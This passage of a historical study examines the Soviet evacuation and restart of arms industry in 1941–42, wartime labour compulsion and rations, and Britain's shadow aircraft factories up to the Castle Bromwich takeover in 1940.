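Stalin ordered the destruction of any plant or stocks that could not leave. Under a directive of 29 June, officials were not to leave the enemy a single locomotive or wagon. Crews could move a lathe by train, but not a coal seam or a dam. Between the first and second halves of 1941, the country's supplies of coal and electricity fell by a third, and those of iron and steel by as much as half. The evacuation therefore saved much more of the arms industry than of the mines and furnaces that supplied it. Much food also stayed behind because there was too little time and transport to move it.

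The Soviet Union could lose the use of a factory without the enemy capturing it. Early on 29 August two evacuation trains left Leningrad and got through the junction at Mga, which bombs had already wrecked. Magnitogorsky Metall's *The Rear and the Front* (2020), a newspaper chronicle of the war, records them as the last trains out before the rail link closed. The city's factories then had to work under siege or stand idle, and the city had also lost the electricity from its hydroelectric stations.

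### Why German aircraft did not stop the trains

Potemkina lists air raids among the things that made the evacuation harder, and some of the unclaimed belongings in the depots came from evacuees killed in the raids. But trains still got through Mga after its station was bombed, until the German army closed the route. To stop the evacuation from the air, Germany would have had to hit many junctions and keep hitting them as crews repaired the track. Its air force in the east mostly supported the army, and had no heavy bomber fleets comparable to those Britain and the United States later sent against German railways.

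In the autumn of 1941, trains stood outside Moscow for up to 16 days. The Council's complaints about them concerned congestion and a shortage of wagons, even though stationary trains should have made good targets. This suggests that problems on the Soviet railways delayed the evacuation more than German air attacks did, at least around Moscow. The causes of delay and loss elsewhere are less certain, because historians have not analysed why some plants set out and never arrived. Bombing may account for some of them.

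### The second wave

In the summer of 1942 German armies advanced towards Stalingrad and the Caucasus oilfields, and the Soviet evacuation east resumed. Several places where the Council had opened depots in September 1941, among them Stalingrad and Kotelnikovo, were now in the path of the advance. This second wave carried fuel and food as well as machinery. Officials had removed 31,500 tons of oil products from Tuapse, on the Black Sea, by the end of August, and 152,800 tons of grain, about two-thirds of it wheat, from the Stavropol region by the end of September. One historian counts 830 enterprises that had reached the Urals by that autumn, compared with the 667 in the count for 1941. The increase may come partly from the second wave and partly from a looser definition of an enterprise.

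## Restarting moved factories: Chelyabinsk and the Soviet recovery

Chelyabinsk, in the southern Urals, had a large tractor plant, so it was better equipped than most towns to take in evacuated factories. In the autumn of 1941 the plant absorbed much of a tank works from Leningrad and a diesel engine works from Kharkov. People called the combined works Tankograd, or "Tank City".

The main study of the town is Lennart Samuelson's *Tankograd* (2011), which follows it from the 1900s to the 1950s. Chelyabinsk was long closed to foreigners, and according to a review in Baltic Worlds, Samuelson used central and local archives that earlier researchers could not see. Many details of the restart also appear in an article N. P. Shmakova wrote for the fortieth anniversary of the Soviet victory. It draws on factory and party records, but it has the official tone of its time and credits nearly every success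 to enthusiasm, so its dates and machine counts are more useful than its explanations.

### Three factories on one site

The Politburo, the party's highest committee, decided in June 1940 that the tractor plant should also make tanks. The plant assembled its first KV heavy tanks at the end of that year. The Uralmash works in Sverdlovsk made the hulls, according to Tank Archives (2018), a website on Soviet armour. Chelyabinsk therefore had a tank in production when the war began, although it was still making tractors.

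In August 1941 the GKO decided to move the tank production of Leningrad's Kirov works to Chelyabinsk. The works sent some of its machines and about 3,000 workers and specialists, but the siege kept it from sending everything. On 4 October, when Leningrad had been without a rail link for more than a month, Stalin told the city's party leaders to draw up a plan within a day for moving the rest. Two days later the Chelyabinsk tractor plant was renamed the Kirov works. About 8,000 people eventually came from Leningrad, while others stayed and kept making tanks in the besieged city.

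The Kharkov engine works received its evacuation orders on 5 July, but its first train did not leave until 18 September. The last left a month later, and the works was assembling engines in Chelyabinsk by November. It brought its own equipment, methods and managers, and became the engine department of the combined plant. Sverdlovsk became a second source of tank diesels. *Staffing the diesel production of Factory No. 76* (Melnikov and Sharazikov, 2012) describes how a diesel shop from the Kirov works moved into the existing Urals turbine works there in July and August 1941.

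The three factories had worked in different ways. The Kirov works had made many kinds of machinery, some of them one at a time. The tractor plant had used flow production, in which each part passes along a line of machines and each worker repeats one operation. Managers had to choose a single method while builders were still putting up the 17 new workshops, which had a total area of 100,000 square metres. A former shop manager remembered machines making tank parts before the shops had roofs, and bonfires burning under the hulls because the armour was too cold to touch.

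Open fires in unroofed buildings would have been dangerous within range of bombers. But *Economic warfare and the battlefield on the eastern front* points out that the German air force never attempted strategic bombing of the Soviet rear. Managers in Chelyabinsk could therefore put speed before protection and did not have to scatter or hide the work.

### A press in a fortnight

The best-known story of the restart, which Harrison retells, comes from the memoir of Vasily Emelianov, a defence industry manager whom Stalin sent to Chelyabinsk that autumn. A plant that made tank hulls needed a heavy press to stamp turret parts. Workers had laid the concrete foundations but had not begun to install the press, which Emelianov pointed out would take four to six months in peacetime. A colleague suggested bringing in camp beds and food so that work could continue around the clock. The managers agreed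 on a target of 17 days, and the press was running within a fortnight.

Emelianov was responsible for the result, and the memoir appeared in a Soviet collection in 1980, so it may well be flattering to everyone involved. The peacetime figure may also have included the foundations. Working round the clock instead of one shift a day would cut four months to about six weeks. The rest of the saving must have come from larger crews, skipped checks or a generous peacetime estimate, all of which are possible. Shmakova reports a similar achievement at the tractor plant, which took 30 days to install a 15-ton hammer for forging crankshafts without stopping work in the shop around it, but this source is at least as celebratory.

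### Changing to the T-34

The combined plant stopped making tractors in November 1941. By Shmakova's figures, it made 5.5 times as many KV tanks in the last quarter of the year as in the third, and 25 times as many by June 1942 as a year earlier. These multiples are large partly because the plant had made very few tanks to begin with.

The government wanted still more. An order of 27 December 1941, translated in Tank Archives' *Order of the People's Commissariat of Defense #80-Mss* (2019), required the plant to build 435 KVs in January and to raise daily output from 12 to 17 over the month. With the T-34s required from three other factories, the total was 1,423 heavy and medium tanks. The whole country averaged about half as many, 715 a month, in the first quarter of 1942. Such targets show how much pressure managers were under, but they are a poor guide to what the factories could make.

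In the summer of 1942 German troops were approaching Stalingrad, whose tractor factory was one of the main producers of the T-34 medium tank. The GKO told Chelyabinsk to start making the T-34 while continuing to build the KV. The drawings arrived on 20 July. Within four days every shop had a list of the parts it was to make. The plant had to install 1,200 machines, move up to 700 others, and design and make several thousand dies, patterns and tools. It finished its first T-34 on 22 August, 33 days after receiving the drawings, and had built 30 by the end of the month. In October it met its T-34 plan.

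History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production* notes that the plant had already been making T-34 components since the end of 1941. The 33 days were therefore the time it took to go from making parts to making whole tanks, which is still quick for a plant that kept another tank in production. By March 1944 it had made 5,094 T-34s, or about 265 a month after the first August. Other factories made more, but Chelyabinsk could take over some of the work when the country lost Stalingrad's plant. Soviet output of heavy and medium tanks rose by more than 40 per cent in that quarter.

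### Quick restarts and idle plants

The standard example of a fast recovery is the Kharkov tractor factory, which left in October 1941 and, according to Harrison, took seven weeks to recover. Harrison may have meant the city's locomotive works. Melnikov (2021) says that the locomotive works made the tanks and that the tractor factory had failed to start tank production before the war. The locomotive works moved into a large railway wagon factory in Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals. A popular Russian account on www1.ru (2026) dates the first T-34 off the assembly line there to 18 December. That was about eight weeks after Kharkov fell, so seven weeks is roughly right, though perhaps a little low.

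The slowest plants were still idle at the end of 1942 because they lacked workers. Harrison attributes the wide variation in restart times to shortages of workers, transport, power, housing and consumer goods in the receiving regions.

The quickest plants had the advantage of moving into large buildings that already had power and cranes, and the Kharkov engine makers arrived with their own managers. They also made tanks, which had priority for almost all resources. A factory with a lower priority could lose its building or its workers to a more urgent one, as the Stalin car works did when weapons plants took the best sites. Well-documented cases are mostly the successful ones, so restarting in seven or eight weeks is unlikely to have been typical. Aircraft output did not recover until the third quarter of 1942, whereas it would have recovered by early that year if most aircraft factories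 had restarted that quickly.

### The national fall and recovery

Harrison compiled the output of the main weapons from Soviet archives and earlier published figures. The table gives monthly averages.

| Period | Aircraft | Heavy and medium tanks | Light tanks | Guns | Shells, bombs and mortar shells (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941, 1st quarter | 993 | 265 | 83 | 1,247 | 3.8 |
| 2nd quarter | 993 | 365 | 90 | 2,020 | 5.3 |
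| 3rd quarter | 2,200 | 477 | 184 | 4,605 | 9.9 |
| 4th quarter | 1,059 | 384 | 348 | 5,644 | 8.7 |
| 1942, 1st quarter | 1,247 | 715 | 845 | 7,990 | 6.3 |
| 2nd quarter | 2,001 | 1,084 | 1,029 | 9,889 | 8.7 |
| 3rd quarter | 2,463 | 1,549 | 818 | 12,781 | 13.7 |
| 4th quarter | 2,768 | 1,688 | 512 | 12,037 | 14.7 |
| 1943, whole year | 2,904 | 1,551 | 449 | 10,858 | 14.6 |

Aircraft production suffered most, and deliveries took about nine months to regain their earlier level. Even so, they averaged more than 2,100 a month in 1942, compared with fewer than 900 in 1940. Output of heavy and medium tanks had more than recovered by the first quarter of 1942. Total tank output never fell, because factories nearly doubled their production of light tanks, which were weaker.

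The gun totals also do not show that output of anti-aircraft guns fell from 911 a month to 201 and did not regain its earlier level until 1943. This would have been far more serious if the Germans had been bombing the rear. Shell output reached its lowest point a quarter later than aircraft output, perhaps partly because the chemical industry had a bad year in 1942.

Arms production recovered while most of industry did not. According to an official report that Harrison found in the archives, total industrial output at the end of 1941 was half the pre-war level. The country had almost stopped making ball bearings, cable and rolled non-ferrous metals, and the railways were loading about a third as much as before the war.

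The official figures probably make the fall look somewhat worse than it was, because they undercounted weapons. *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945* (Harrison, 1989) shows this for the engineering industries. Weapons were probably about three-fifths of their output in 1940. Weapons output had grown at least fourfold by 1944, which alone should have brought the total to about 240 per cent of the 1940 level. The official index put all engineering output at only 158 per cent, which would be possible only if the output of civilian machinery were negative. In Harrison's own index, with 1940 as 100, weapons output was 159 in 1941, 317 in 1942, 393 in 1943 and 435 in 1944. Harrison roughly estimates that the Soviet Union outproduced Germany in munitions by about five to three from 1941 to 1944.

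### What paid for the recovery

The extra weapons came largely at the expense of the rest of the economy. Between 1940 and 1942 the economy as a whole shrank by at least two-fifths, while the armed forces and the arms industry needed more of almost everything. According to official reports, the arms industry's share of rolled steel rose from 13 per cent in 1940 to 49 per cent in 1942, its share of transport from 11 to 44 per cent, and its share of fuel and power from 19 to 75 per cent. The reports may not have defined the arms industry consistently, so these increases are approximate.

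Estimates of the total burden in 1942 also vary. In a 1994 paper, Harrison put domestically financed defence spending at 70 per cent of GDP, up from 17 or 18 per cent in 1940. Harrison's later figure of more than 60 per cent is less precise, but Harrison had by then published a full revision of the Soviet wartime accounts. Either share is extraordinarily high for a country as poor as the Soviet Union.

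Harrison calls the Soviet economy of 1942 excessively mobilised and thinks it could have lasted only a few more months. Total consumption was half what it had been in 1940. New investment did not replace the machinery and buildings that were wearing out, and stocks of goods fell sharply. Output of basic materials and power stayed between a third and a half of the pre-war level. An arms factory in this position may keep producing for months by using up steel, fuel and spare parts that no one is replacing, but it stops when they run out, however many machines it has saved.

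The moved plants had made the problem worse by overloading the Urals and Siberia, and saving more of them would not have helped without coal or workers. Harrison still thinks the evacuation made the country's military survival possible. Both can be true, because the army needed tanks at once, while the damage to mines, railways and farms took longer to affect the front.

A collapse might also have come suddenly. One soldier or worker could do little to decide the war, so each person's reason to hold out depended on what others were likely to do. If many people had expected defeat and stopped working or fighting, others would have had more reason to stop too. In *The USSR and Total War*, Harrison (2005) uses a model of individual choices to work out when such a collapse becomes more or less likely, and how Stalin, Hitler and Roosevelt could each affect the odds. The model cannot show how close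 the country came to collapse, but it helps explain why a fairly small improvement in supplies or in the news from the front might have mattered so much.

Both improved in the winter of 1942–43. The victory at Stalingrad ended the long retreat, and the government could begin to put extra resources into civilian production instead of the war effort. The relocation of industry was complete by then, and more foreign aid was arriving. Most of it came through Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied the Allies with equipment, food and materials, but Britain also sent aid. Harrison estimates that aid made up about 5 per cent of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942, and about 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944.

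Aid made up a larger share of some kinds of equipment. In 1942, 2,530 of the 23,487 tanks that reached the front, or about 11 per cent, were foreign, according to Tank Archives' *Table of arrivals of tanks at the front lines in 1941* (2022), which also covers 1942. The Red Army fought mostly with Soviet weapons throughout the war, but relied more on its allies for vehicles, radios, telephone cable, fuel and food. Soviet industry had given up these things to make weapons, so their value to the war effort was probably greater than their share of total resources suggests.

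Most of the recovery in arms production took place during 1942, when Lend-Lease aid was still at the lower level, so it is hard to credit aid with the recovery. Aid helped the country sustain a level of production it had already reached. Harrison doubts that aid could have achieved much without factories and institutions able to use it, and points out that sub-Saharan Africa has recently received a similar share of its income in aid, with very mixed results.

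Better central planning seems to have been more a result of the recovery than a cause. In the first year and a half of the war, Stalin's senior colleagues ran the main arms industries through emergency orders. Part of Gosplan closely followed 120 large arms producers, but much of the rest of the agency was still drawing up plans for supplies that no longer existed. The government did not set up a single system for allocating labour or a committee to coordinate the economy until November and December 1942. By then, tank and gun output was several times its level a year and a half earlier.

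### Moved plants or existing ones

The evacuation deserves only part of the credit for the Soviet recovery. Some of the weapons of 1942 came from plants that had never moved, and others were made on evacuated machines installed in eastern factories. Still, Marshal Zhukov wrote that moving and restoring the factories meant as much for the country's fate as the greatest battles of the war.

The evidence that moved plants contributed to the recovery is strongest for aircraft. The share of the aircraft industry east of the Urals rose from 7 per cent in 1940 to 77 per cent in 1942, more than in any other branch of the arms industry. Some of that rise reflects the loss of the western plants. But total deliveries more than doubled over the same period, so the east must have gained a lot of capacity, most of which must have come from the west. Harrison thinks historians have still not fully explained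 how the industry managed this.

Ammunition production, by contrast, was spread across hundreds of plants in 1943. Shells are fairly simple to make, and the army needed so many that a few large works could not have made them all. The ammunition ministry's plants produced only about half of the output by value. At least a third came from dozens of agencies, many with little connection to the arms industry, such as the timber and electrical ministries. Some of these plants may also have been evacuated, but many must have been local factories converted on site.

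The tank industry depended on both moved and unmoved factories. The order for January 1942 assigned 430 T-34s to the Kharkov works, which had moved to Nizhny Tagil, and 558, more than half the total, to factories in Stalingrad and Gorky, which had not moved. These Volga plants helped the country through the winter while the evacuated ones were starting up. Over the whole of 1942, by Shmakova's figures, factories in the Urals made all of the heavy tanks and more than 60 per cent of the T-34s.

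Historians disagree about how useful the Chelyabinsk tractor plant's peacetime design was in wartime. According to the review in Baltic Worlds, Samuelson shows that planners organised the plant's civilian production from the start so that it could quickly adapt to war. Melnikov is much more sceptical. None of the three big new tractor plants managed to start producing tanks in the early 1930s or at the end of the decade, and the state had to turn to older works in Kharkov and Leningrad with long experience of building machinery. Melnikov adds that Chelyabinsk made very little use of tractor-making methods after the autumn of 1941.

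These views are partly compatible. The tractor plant's workshops and foundries suited a tank factory even if its own staff did not know how to build tanks, and the evacuees brought the special machinery and the experience. About 14,000 of the plant's workers came from Leningrad, Kharkov, Stalingrad and Moscow, and the Chelyabinsk region sent 10,000 from other industries. KV production rose sharply when the newcomers arrived, which supports Melnikov's view, but the plant also stopped making tractors then, so the rise cannot be credited to them alone.

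For tanks, how soon production could restart seems to have depended on the eastern plants, and how much it could grow seems to have depended on the evacuated people and machines. Nobody has measured the two contributions separately, and it may not be possible to do so. The Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* reports a new archival count of 329 enterprises, whole or in part, that restarted in the southern Urals, many of which became part of factories already there. A KV built at Chelyabinsk in 1942 could have a hull from Uralmash, an engine made on machines from Kharkov, and a gun from a factory evacuated to Sverdlovsk.

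## Keeping people at work: rations and compulsion in the Soviet rear

In early 1942 the Soviet arms industry was short of workers almost everywhere. The aircraft ministry had 215,000 unfilled jobs, and the tank, armament, ammunition and shipbuilding ministries had another 150,000 between them. Much of the skilled workforce of the south and west had died in combat or was living under German occupation. By Harrison's estimate, the working population, including the armed forces, fell from 87 million in 1940 to 55 million in 1942. Over the same two years, the number of people who served in the forces or supplied them grew by at least 11 million.

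The Soviet government drafted people into factories, made it a crime to leave, and tied food to work. Historians agree that it did this on an enormous scale, but disagree about how well the compulsion worked and how many people would have stayed without it.

### Where the workers came from

Eight days after the invasion, the government set up a labour distribution committee, which mainly conscripted able-bodied civilians without jobs. Over the whole war, the state mobilised some 15 million people for work in the rear, according to *Fortress Dark and Stern* (2021), a history of the home front by Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer. *The USSR Home Front and World War II*, Haynes's review of the book, explains that they included women, the very young, the old, the disabled and prisoners.

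Harrison found archival figures for the 853,000 people who joined six arms ministries in 1942. The table gives them in thousands, and rounding affects some totals.

| Ministry | Conscripted civilians | Training schools | Army conscripts | Prisoners and exiles | Volunteers, transfers and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament | 80 | 41 | 51 | 11 | 41 | 225 |
| Aircraft | 54 | 64 | 17 | 14 | 60 | 208 |
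| Ammunition | 48 | 30 | 12 | 24 | 66 | 180 |
| Mortars | 81 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 108 |
| Tanks | 14 | 15 | 39 | 10 | 15 | 93 |
| Shipbuilding | 7 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 39 |
| All six | 285 | 175 | 129 | 68 | 196 | 853 |

Conscripted civilians made up a third of the recruits. Well over half were brought in by compulsion, counting also prisoners, exiles and army conscripts, who were usually men unfit for combat. Aircraft plants needed more skilled workers and got their largest group from training schools, while three-quarters of the mortar industry's recruits were conscripted civilians. The table counts only arrivals, not how many were still at work a few months later.

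In the Urals the industrial workforce grew from 956,000 in 1940 to 1.5 million in 1945, and in Chelyabinsk province it roughly doubled, to 358,000. Mamyachenkov, Anisimov and Shvedov (2021), in *Great Patriotic War and Labor Resources of Urals Industry*, estimate that Chelyabinsk and neighbouring Sverdlovsk provinces each received at least 200,000 evacuated workers. Other workers came from the villages, which also supplied most of the army's recruits. Able-bodied men fell from 36 per cent of the collective-farm workforce to 13 per cent by 1945. On one farm near Moscow, eight or ten women harnessed themselves together to pull a plough.

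By 1943 the towns had few people left to draft. Officials sent hundreds of thousands of Central Asian peasants to eastern towns, where some worksites had workers of more than fifty nationalities, according to *The Labor System in Crisis*, a chapter of Goldman and Filtzer's book. Industry, collective farms and local councils competed for workers, and the leaders of the Central Asian republics demanded their people back.

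### The decree of 26 December 1941

Absence from work and quitting without permission were crimes before the invasion, and courts convicted perhaps three million people of them between 1940 and June 1941. When war came, the government cut holidays and made overtime compulsory. On 26 December 1941, it put arms workers under something close to military discipline. Anyone who left a war plant without permission was a "labour deserter", whom a military tribunal could send to a prison or labour camp for several years. On 11 October 1942, the government extended the decree to textile workers (Okolotin 2024).

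Workers in the receiving towns had good reasons to leave. The population of Kamensk-Uralsky, in the Urals, doubled to 100,000 in a few weeks of 1941–42. The town had no sewage system, and its residents could use the bathhouse only once every 37 days. One factory in Chapaevsk, near the Volga, had 40 spoons for the 1,400 workers it had to feed.

Haynes, citing Goldman and Filtzer, reports that courts convicted 9.8 million workers of absenteeism or illegal quitting from 1940 to 1945. Most lost part of their pay. About 385,000 labour deserters went to the Gulag, the system of labour camps and colonies. Harrison reports that tribunals handled about 200,000 cases of unauthorised quitting a year under the December decree, which would come to well over 600,000 by the end of the war. The Gulag and tribunal figures come from different studies and may cover different offences, but the gap between them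 suggests that many of those convicted never reached a camp.

The economic historian Martin Kragh (2011), in *Stalinist Labour Coercion during World War II*, names four limits on enforcement: collusion, the cost of searching for offenders, overloaded administration, and convictions in the offender's absence. Courts could sentence runaways whom nobody had found, so a high number of convictions is partly a sign that enforcement was failing. The leadership wanted results and simplified the procedures while the danger lasted. Even so, actual punishment remained inefficient, according to Kragh (2011), in *Soviet Labour Law during the Second World War*.

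### The labour army and the factory colonies

Ordinary arms workers could not legally quit, but other workers had even less choice. Depretto (2013), in *The categories of forced labor in the Urals during WWII*, describes four groups. Camp prisoners and "special settlers", people whom the state had exiled to remote settlements, had been in the Urals since the 1930s. The war added prisoners of war and the "labour soldiers" of the labour army. The labour soldiers were mostly from nationalities the government distrusted, above all Soviet Germans, whom it had deported to the east. Haynes also counts the Central Asian conscripts among the labour soldiers. Depretto stresses that the four groups overlapped and were hard to tell apart.

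The GKO also ordered new prison colonies next to factories, and these colonies held 225,000 people. Harrison says that these prisoners, like the far larger number in the camps, typically worked in mining, logging and construction. Prisoners and exiles made up only 8 per cent of the arms ministries' recruits in 1942, and the largest group of them went to ammunition plants. Their labour therefore mattered more for supplying timber, minerals and buildings than for making weapons.

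Gulag prisoners had the lowest priority for food. In 1942 about one in five died of hunger, cold and overwork, as Harrison reports in the 2008 chapter. More than 600,000 died over the war years. The camp system was also poor at getting work from the prisoners who survived. Karlo Štajner, an Austrian communist in a camp at Norilsk, in the far north, dug gravel in a brigade with a daily quota. The guards earned a bonus if the brigade met the quota, and drove the prisoners through deep snow if it did not. The pit manager often signed that the brigade had met its quota whether or not it had. This helped keep the prisoners alive but made the pit's output figures unreliable.

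### Bread as pay

Money was a weak incentive because there was little to buy. Average monthly pay in Chelyabinsk's industry rose from 359 roubles in 1940 to 625 in 1945, but prices at the markets where peasants sold their own produce were ten times their pre-war level in 1943. Much of the value of a job therefore came from the ration card and canteen meals.

Rations depended on a person's work. An American diplomatic telegram of early 1942, published by the U.S. State Department, describes the lower categories. Office workers were entitled to 500 grams of bread a day and about a third less of other foods than the category above them. Adult dependants and children under 12 were entitled to 400 grams of bread and roughly a quarter of the other foods allowed to the category above office workers. Apart from bread, the authorities issued only about half of the goods on the cards in January. Bread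 supplies a little over two kilocalories per gram, so 500 grams provided roughly 1,100 kilocalories a day, about half of what an adult needs for light work. Many workers also got meals at their workplace.

Miners and others in heavy jobs received more food, as did arms workers, skilled workers and senior managers, according to Alexopoulos's (2018) review of *Hunger and War*, a 2015 collection edited by Wendy Z. Goldman and Donald Filtzer. Goldman and Filtzer argue that the differences mostly reflected how much energy people used, and only secondarily incentives to produce. Hessler's (2016) review of the collection contrasts this with the older view that the state designed rations to favour the workers it valued most. The two motives are hard to separate for miners, who needed more food and were also important to the state. But extra food for managers had little to do with energy needs, and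 neither did cutting the rations of workers who missed their output norms. Those cuts could also defeat their own purpose, since a weaker worker was likely to miss the next norm too.

Almost nobody could live on the official ration. Factories started their own farms, and households grew potatoes on small plots, traded possessions for food or bought it at the peasant markets. Canteens served 16 billion meals in 1943. The following year they gave out 4.3 billion doses of vitamins, because people who lived mainly on potatoes and grain soon became deficient. Some managers took food for themselves, while others diverted supplies meant for someone else to their starving workers. Theft was common. A young woman at a cotton factory soaked her clothes in cotton oil so that her little brother could suck it out at home.

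Workers who left a job could lose their ration card, canteen meals and plot of land, which gave them a reason to stay that did not depend on the police. But hunger also pushed people to leave, especially conscripted workers from villages where their families still had some food, and many of them fled home.

### Hunger among the best fed

The state took a larger share of the grain harvest in every year of the war than it had in 1940. Harrison credits this with preventing urban famine everywhere except besieged Leningrad, whereas in the First World War hungry cities had helped bring down the government. Filtzer's later work on death registers, in *Hunger and War*, makes that judgement look too favourable. The food supply did not suffer a general collapse, but a great many people in industrial towns far from the front still starved.

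Hessler summarises Filtzer's finding that deaths came in two waves. In the first, from late 1941 through 1942, the dead were disproportionately infants, the old and the sick, who died from a combination of evacuation, hunger, measles and typhus. The second wave peaked in 1943 and 1944 and mainly killed men aged 30 to 59. They died of starvation, often together with tuberculosis, which was the largest cause of deaths above the 1940 level in those two years in every region of the rear except Moscow.

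By 1944 starvation victims included male arms workers, the best-fed civilians in the country. They did heavy work for long hours, and rations did not vary with body size, so a large man could starve on a card that kept a smaller woman alive. The arms industry then employed 2.8 million people, its wartime peak. Output could stay high while workers were dying of hunger because people can work for months on too little food before they die. For the same reason, the production figures for 1942 leave out part of the harm to workers, which came later.

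### Whether coercion raised output

Output per worker in the main Soviet arms industries at least doubled during the war, but it also rose in the arms industries of the other great powers, whose labour laws were very different. All of these industries were moving from small batches to long production runs and using machines and hours that had been idle. Productivity fell in Soviet coal mines, despite heavy compulsion of the miners in 1942, and it also fell in British, German and Japanese mines. Arms plants had first call on supplies, which complicates the comparison between arms production and mining. Still, if Soviet law had made much difference to how hard people worked, the productivity trend in at least one Soviet industry should have differed from the trend in other countries. Harrison concludes that the economic effects of compulsion were probably limited.

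This is convincing about effort but less so about where people worked. By one estimate that Goldman and Filtzer quote, the economy received only just over half of the workers the state mobilised in 1943, and arms plants got 30 per cent fewer than they were allocated. Despite these shortfalls, a plant that received 70 per cent of its allocation could run many machines that would otherwise have stood idle, and so many people would probably not have gone to an overcrowded town in the Urals by choice. Compulsion may also have let the state keep workers on lower pay and less food than they would otherwise have accepted.

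Harrison argues that compulsion mattered mainly because it convinced everyone that nobody could gain by standing aside while others did their share. In the first weeks of the war many workers were tempted to wait and see, which could have set off the kind of collapse that Harrison's model describes. A credible threat against shirkers reassured the others that they were not making sacrifices alone.

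Mass desertion is a problem for this argument, since a worker who sees neighbours leave without punishment has little reason to feel reassured. Goldman and Filtzer write of "the failure of repression" and consider the labour laws harsher on paper than in practice. Bucher (2023), reviewing their book *Fortress Dark and Stern*, reports that shortages of every kind made the harshest rules hard to enforce. Khlevniuk (2023), in *Listening to the Soviet Union's "Silent" Majority*, likewise treats large-scale evasion as a substantial part of how citizens dealt with the state. The timing supports Harrison a little. The labour system was at its worst in 1942–43, and after Stalingrad the country could withstand some desertion because fewer people expected to lose.

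Haynes finds it strange to call the system a "failure" when it convicted millions and sent 385,000 labour deserters to the Gulag, and points out that no other country treated its own workers so harshly. Haynes is right about the scale, but the laws could ruin hundreds of thousands of lives and still fail to stop most of the people who wanted to leave. Goldman and Filtzer are asking whether the laws kept people in their jobs, and their evidence on that question is stronger.

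Khlevniuk (2022), in *The Soviet Home Front during the Great Patriotic War*, argues that extreme mobilisation worked only because leaders kept adjusting it deliberately and people below them did so spontaneously. Factory gardens and the manager who fed workers from someone else's supplies both fit this description. If the government had enforced every rule, it might have lost more workers to prison and starvation than it kept at work.

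### Why most people stayed

Most workers stayed, and fear cannot be the whole reason if the chances of escaping were good. Bucher reports that people said they endured the hardship willingly, though they resented managers and officials who did not share it. *Miracles on the home front*, a review in Australian Book Review, reports that the reviewer's Russian friends said much the same in the late 1960s. Survivors probably remembered the war more kindly after victory than they had felt about it in 1942, and few people would have told a Soviet official that they wanted to stop. But these accounts agree with one another, and with the fact that the factories kept going when enforcement was weak.

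Harrison thinks that Russian national feeling mattered more than loyalty to the Soviet system. Haynes adds that most workers in every country at war, including Nazi Germany, supported their government, so Soviet workers' support is weak evidence of what they thought of Stalin's rule. Post-Soviet historians still disagree about what motivated these workers, and Romanov (2020) links their approaches to "anti-Soviet" and "neo-Soviet" views of the past.

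Germany's conduct gave people another reason to hold out. At first, more than a few Soviet citizens hoped that Hitler would free the non-Russian borderlands, return land to peasants, or at least run a milder dictatorship than Stalin's. The genocidal character of German plans took time to become clear, so knowledge of it cannot explain why people went on working in the autumn of 1941. That knowledge became more important as the Red Army recaptured towns and people in the rear learned what had happened there. By then, even workers who hated their factory and its director could see that a German victory would be worse.

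## Duplicating and scattering plants: British aircraft production to 1941

Britain had no territory as remote as the Urals, but before the war the Air Ministry, which ordered the RAF's aircraft, thought the area west of a line from the Bristol Channel to central Scotland relatively safe from bombing. Only three of the seventeen main aircraft and engine firms were there. Ten were in the most dangerous area, the south and east. *Factories and Plant* (Hornby, 1958), an official history, reports that an official committee found in the mid-1930s that moving those ten was feasible. But moving them would have interrupted rearmament, and in 1935 the ministry assured some of the firms that it would not press them to leave before April 1940. Britain instead set up second sources for its most important aircraft and engines, and scattered the original plants only after the bombing began.

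### Factories run by car makers

The shadow factories of 1936 were a way to spend money quickly. Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* describes how the Air Ministry brought forward £12 million of planned spending without working out whether anyone could build the aircraft. The faster spending implied about 4,000 aircraft a year, more than the existing firms could make, so the ministry paid for new factories and asked car manufacturers to run them for a fee.

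The most urgent job was to make 4,000 of the Bristol Aeroplane Company's Mercury engines by April 1939. The ministry wanted each car firm to make half of the engine, so that the firms would learn enough to build whole engines in a war. Bristol and the car firms wanted to divide the engine into many more sections, each made by one firm. This would require only one set of jigs and gauges for each part, when toolmakers were already overloaded. Disney, an Air Ministry official, objected that the scheme would be cumbersome and vulnerable to air attack, but ministers accepted it because of the deadline.

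Austin made the crankshafts, Standard the cylinders, Rover the connecting rods and pistons, Humber the blowers and Daimler the crankcases. Austin and Bristol assembled the engines. The group delivered its first engine in November 1937, but any one of its factories could limit the output of the whole group. When orders ran short early in 1938, Disney advised the managers to slow down to the pace of the slowest firm, since extra parts from the others would only have piled up. A bomb on the cylinder factory would have held up the group in much the same way. Hornby thinks the efficiency of this arrangement probably did much to make up for later losses to bombing.

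The ministry was more cautious with the second engine group, which it formed in 1939. Its four firms worked in two pairs, and each pair made a complete engine, so losing one factory would stop only half the output. But the ministry put these factories beside the first group's in Coventry and Birmingham, because the managers and skilled workers were there. A heavy raid on either city could therefore hit several supposedly independent plants at once.

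Later duplicates were much further apart. Rolls-Royce made its Merlin engine, which powered the Spitfire and the Hurricane, at Derby and Crewe. In 1939 it got approval for another large factory near Glasgow, where it had to train most of the workers. Ford began delivering Merlins from Manchester in 1941. Politics sometimes helped spread factories out. In January 1937 the government announced an aircraft factory near Reading, west of London. Members of Parliament complained that bombers could easily reach the site and that it did nothing for areas of high unemployment. Before the end of the month the government was looking for a site in Lancashire, and the factory went to Speke, near Liverpool.

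The first shadow factories for airframes made whole aircraft, but they depended on settled designs. They built two bombers, the Fairey Battle and the Bristol Blenheim. By the time production started in 1938, the Battle was obsolete and newer types had overtaken the Blenheim. Ritchie considers the later schemes far more successful, mainly because designs were changing less quickly by then.

### Castle Bromwich

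The largest shadow factory was at Castle Bromwich, on the edge of Birmingham. The government approved it in 1938 as a second source of Spitfires, which until then came only from Supermarine in Southampton. Lord Nuffield, the car manufacturer, agreed to run it. The factory had more than a million square feet of floor space and a planned capacity of 240 aircraft a month.

By May 1940 the factory had delivered none. On 20 May Lord Beaverbrook, the head of the new Ministry of Aircraft Production, told Vickers-Armstrong, Supermarine's parent company, to take over. Vickers found that the factory still lacked tools and that its system for moving work through the machine shop had completely broken down. Vickers brought in an equipment manufacturer, Joseph Lucas, to reorganise the shop, ordered 24 more jigs for assembling wings, and lent experienced staff from its other works.

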